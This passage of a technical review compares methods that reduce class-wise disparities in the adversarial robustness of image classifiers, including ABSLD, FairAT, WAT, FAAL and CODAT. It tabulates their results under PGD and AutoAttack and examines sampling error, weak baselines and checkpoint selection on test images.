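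In a first experiment, a ResNet-18 was adversarially trained with PGD on soft labels that lowered the probability of the correct class by 0.2 for all ten classes. The reduction was then changed to 0.05 for the hard classes and 0.35 for the easy ones. Robust accuracy under PGD rose from 24.2% to 30.2% on cats and from 30.9% to 39.1% on deer, while the average stayed at about 52%.

Their full method, anti-bias soft label distillation (ABSLD), takes the labels from a teacher, a larger network that is already robust. A temperature T controls their sharpness by raising each of the teacher's probabilities to the power 1/T and rescaling them to add up to 1. If the teacher gives an image of a cat the probabilities 0.60 for cat, 0.30 for dog and 0.10 for car, the results are:

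| Temperature | Cat | Dog | Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.27 |

Every class starts at T = 1. After each epoch, ABSLD compares the student's loss R_k on attacked images of class k with the mean over classes and updates

$$T_k\leftarrow T_k-0.1\cdot\frac{R_k-\bar R}{\max_j|R_j-\bar R|}$$

With the losses from the earlier example, each epoch would lower the temperature for cats by 0.1, raise it for cars by 0.1, and leave it unchanged for dogs. Because each deviation is divided by the largest one, the temperature of the most extreme class always changes by a full step, however small its deviation. The limits on the temperature, usually 0.5 and 5, therefore matter a good deal. A second set of temperatures, updated in the same way, applies to unaltered images.

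The adaptive rule worked better than fixed temperatures. When Zhao and colleagues fixed T at 0.5 for hard classes and 5 for easy ones, worst-class robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 24.4%, against 31.0% with the adaptive rule, and the average was almost five points lower. They also report a smaller gap between training and test loss than with class weights, and suggest that soft labels reduce overfitting class by class.

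Class-specific sharpness also raised worst-class accuracy without a teacher, from 18.0% to 25.7% under AutoAttack when applied to plain label smoothing. Average accuracy fell from 47.2% to 46.1%, unlike in the first experiment. The two versions of the method differ, but the attack may also contribute to this discrepancy, because soft labels encourage the flat predictions that weaken PGD.

### Hard images and extra labels

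FairAT treats training images with a high loss as hard examples and adds more varied versions of them, whichever class they belong to. If hard images are more common among cats than among cars, cats receive more of the extra data. The method does not depend on class averages from small batches, and it can help a hard image in an otherwise easy class. Variety probably matters because a network that sees the same hard images repeatedly may memorize them. A likely drawback is that the method also adds versions of mislabelled images, since they have a high loss too.

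Amerehi and Healy (2025), in *Narrowing Class-wise Robustness Gaps in Adversarial Training*, instead add outputs to the network, beyond the 1,000 ImageNet classes, that indicate how an image was altered. The label for an attacked image of a cat puts a weight of 0.97 on "cat" and 0.03 on "altered". They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 for 10 epochs and tested it with 40 steps of PGD at a radius of 0.03. The table lists accuracies converted from their errors, and the spread is the standard deviation across classes, in percentage points.

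| Training | Unaltered images (%) | Spread | Under PGD (%) | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.1 | 15.7 | 5.9 | 4.7 |
| PGD | 67.8 | 17.8 | 29.7 | 15.8 |
| PGD with extra labels | 73.3 | 16.8 | 67.3 | 15.3 |

The paper's abstract reports that the extra labels reduce class imbalance by 5.73%, but that figure is the reduction in the spread between classes on unaltered images. Under attack, the spread shrank by only 2.79%, which is less than half a percentage point in absolute terms.

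The large gain in average robustness needs a stronger test. PGD lowers the accuracy of the network with extra labels by only 6 points, compared with 38 for the network without them. A drop that small at this radius often means the attack has failed. PGD may be raising the loss partly by changing the "altered" output, which does not affect the predicted class. An attack aimed only at the 1,000 class outputs would test this, as would AutoAttack, but Amerehi and Healy report neither.

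### Results under AutoAttack

The table compares each method with the training it modifies. Each row takes its results from a single paper. The figures are robust accuracies in percent at a radius of 8/255, with the baseline before the arrow and the method after it. WRN is a wide 34-layer residual network. RSLAD is the distillation method that ABSLD builds on.

| Paper | Dataset, network | Baseline → method | Average | Worst class |
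|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Liu | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | TRADES → WAT | 48.6 → 46.0 | 21.7 → 30.1 |
| Li and Liu | CIFAR-10, WRN | TRADES → WAT | 51.2 → 49.1 | 20.9 → 30.7 |
| Zhang and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 variant | TRADES → FAAL | 49.1 → 48.5 | 20.7 → 33.6 |
| Zhang and colleagues | CIFAR-10, WRN | PGD → FAAL, fine-tuned | 52.5 → 50.8 | 24.4 → 35.7 |
| Zhi and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | PGD → CODAT | 47.0 → 46.6 | 18.8 → 32.3 |
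| Zhi and colleagues | CIFAR-10, WRN | PGD → CODAT | 47.5 → 50.2 | 22.3 → 33.4 |
| Zhao and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | RSLAD → ABSLD | 51.3 → 50.3 | 25.5 → 31.0 |
| Zhi and colleagues | SVHN, ResNet-18 | PGD → CODAT | 47.3 → 46.3 | 31.9 → 38.6 |
| Zhi and colleagues | STL-10, ResNet-18 | PGD → CODAT | 33.9 → 29.5 | 5.8 → 13.3 |
| Li and Liu | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | TRADES → WAT | 23.6 → 22.9 | 1 → 3 |

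The methods cannot be ranked by comparing rows from different papers, because the baselines alone differ too much. The next table shows this with worst-class accuracy under AutoAttack from four papers, for the same three kinds of training on CIFAR-10 with 18-layer networks.

| Training | Li and Liu | Zhang and colleagues | Zhi and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | not tested | 12.9 | 18.8 | 16.8 |
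| TRADES | 21.7 | 20.7 | 24.5 | 25.9 |
| WAT | 30.1 | 30.7 | 30.9 | 29.5 |

WAT's worst-class accuracy varies by only 1.4 points across the four papers, so it is one of the better replicated results in this literature. But its advantage over TRADES ranges from 3.6 to 10.0 points, almost entirely because TRADES's own accuracy varies, so one method can look twice as good as another only because it was compared with a weaker baseline.

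Comparisons within one paper are safer than comparisons across papers. Li and Liu retrained with the adaptive class weights of Benz and colleagues and got a worst-class accuracy of 29.2% and an average of only 40.3%. WAT's worst-class accuracy was similar, at 30.1%, but its average was almost six points higher. Zhi and colleagues also tested CFOL, the method from *Revisiting adversarial training for the worst-performing class*. CFOL uses Hedge-style updates, as WAT does, but it reached only 22.1% on the worst class, less than their TRADES baseline, so targeting the worst class is evidently not enough by itself to improve its accuracy.

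### Which gains exceed the noise

Each CIFAR-10 class has 1,000 test images, so a difference between two worst-class accuracies near 30% has a sampling error of up to about 2 points. The CIFAR-10 gains over ordinary adversarial training in the main table range from 5.5 to 13.5 points, so random variation in the test images cannot explain them.

It is too early to say which of the newer methods is best. In head-to-head tests against WAT on 18-layer networks, CODAT led by 1.4 points, ABSLD by 1.5 and FAAL by about 3. The first two leads are within sampling error, and none of the tables shows how much results vary across repeated training runs.

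On CIFAR-100, WAT's rise from 1% to 3% amounts to two more images out of 100. ABSLD's gains there are more convincing because Zhao and colleagues average over the worst ten classes. That average rose from 3.7% to 5.6% in a ResNet-18 and from 3.3% to 6.7% in a smaller network, MobileNet-v2. The MobileNet-v2 gain is more than three times its sampling error.

Combined scores can make tiny changes look large. Li and Liu's score adds the relative gain on the worst class to the relative change in the average. WAT scores 0.33 on CIFAR-10, where it protects 84 more images of the weakest class, but 1.97 on CIFAR-100, where it protects two more. Zhi and colleagues' "fairness elasticity coefficient" is the exponential of that sum, so it ranks methods in the same order and has the same problem.

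Choosing a checkpoint on the test images also inflates results, especially for the worst class, whose accuracy fluctuates from epoch to epoch. If ten checkpoints were equally good and their measured accuracies differed only by independent sampling errors of 1.5 points, the highest-scoring one would look about 2.3 points better than it is. Successive checkpoints are not independent, so the real bias is probably smaller, but it is still as large as most differences between methods.

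WAT selects its final network by validation loss, which avoids selecting on the test images. Zhang and colleagues report the best results under AutoAttack for networks trained from scratch, which suggests that they selected on the test images, apparently for every method. Zhao and colleagues pick the checkpoint with the highest mean of average and worst-class robustness for every method, and mention no separate validation images. Zhi and colleagues chose CODAT's limit ρ from twenty values by robustness under PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack, apparently on the same test images as their reported results. Selecting on test images could explain some of FAAL's and CODAT's lead over WAT, but not a gain of ten points over ordinary training.

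### What equality costs on average

Average robust accuracy fell in nine of the ten rows of the main table, but some of the drops could be sampling error. The CIFAR-10 average is based on 10,000 images, so a difference between two networks has a sampling error of up to 0.7 points, which is larger than the drops for CODAT (0.4) and FAAL (0.6). WAT clearly lowered the average. All four papers that tested it found an average 2.2 to 2.9 points lower than for TRADES on 18-layer networks.

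The small drops also understate how much accuracy these methods lose. When Zhang and colleagues trained FAAL from scratch, they averaged its weights over training, as CFA does, but they do not mention doing so for TRADES. CODAT's robust accuracy hardly changed, but its standard accuracy fell from 83.8% to 80.6%.

CODAT raised the average in one case, on the wide network, where it beat PGD training by 2.7 points on average and by 11.1 on the worst class. But the baseline looks weak. PGD training reached 47.5% on the wide network, only 0.5 points more than on the much smaller ResNet-18, while Zhang and colleagues' wide PGD-trained network reached 52.5%. The baseline may have overfitted. If so, any method that reduced overfitting would have raised the average.

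FAAL is claimed to make a robust model fair with two epochs of fine-tuning, without lowering its average robust accuracy. Starting from the wide PGD-trained network, the version of FAAL with AWP, which perturbs the network's weights during training, kept the average at 52.5% and raised the worst class from 24.4% to 36.9%. But AWP improves robustness on its own, and without it FAAL's average was 50.8%. When the starting network had already been trained with AWP, the same fine-tuning raised the worst class from 25.8% to 37.0% but lowered the average from 56.2% to 53.9%. In a like-for-like comparison, then, the worst class gained 11 points and the average lost about 2. That is still a good trade for anyone who cares about the weakest class, and it took only two epochs, compared with the 80 that FRL needed in the same trial.

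Zhao and colleagues' best version of ABSLD, a distillation method, adds class weights and class-specific radii and reaches an average accuracy of 49.2% and a worst-class accuracy of 35.0%. In the same paper, TRADES reaches 48.2% and 25.9%. But distillation without any fairness component averages 51.3%, which is 2.1 points higher than the fairer version. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between average and worst-class accuracy persists.

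If ordinary training reaches the lowest possible average robust error, any shift away from that optimum must, in principle, raise the average. Small shifts should barely raise it, as in the two-class Gaussian example, and larger ones should raise it more.

Li and Liu's results for different values of η, which sets how fast WAT shifts its weights, show that in a real network the average falls by increasing amounts for each point the worst class gains. The last column gives the average points lost for each worst-class point gained since the previous row.

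| Training, ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | Average (%) | Worst class (%) | Cost per point gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 48.6 | 21.7 | |
| WAT, η = 0.01 | 47.7 | 22.6 | 1.1 |
| WAT, η = 0.05 | 47.1 | 28.1 | 0.1 |
| WAT, η = 0.1 | 46.0 | 30.1 | 0.5 |
| WAT, η = 0.5 | 44.0 | 31.1 | 2.1 |

The first step, to η = 0.01, does not fit the pattern, because the average falls by a point even though the weights move little, perhaps because WAT sets aside some images for validation. Over the later steps, the drop in the average for each point gained on the worst class rises about twentyfold, though the gain in the last row is too small to distinguish from noise.

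None of these methods has produced a network that is equally robust across classes. In the CIFAR-10 rows of the main table, the worst class is still 14 to 19 points below the average after treatment. The last row of the WAT results has a gap of 13 points, but also the largest loss of average robustness. In these trials, substantially reducing the disparity on CIFAR-10 lowered average robustness by roughly 0 to 3 points, but the results do not show how much full equality would lower it. On STL-10, which has far fewer labelled training images, CODAT raised worst-class robustness by 7.5 points and lowered average robustness by more than 4 points.
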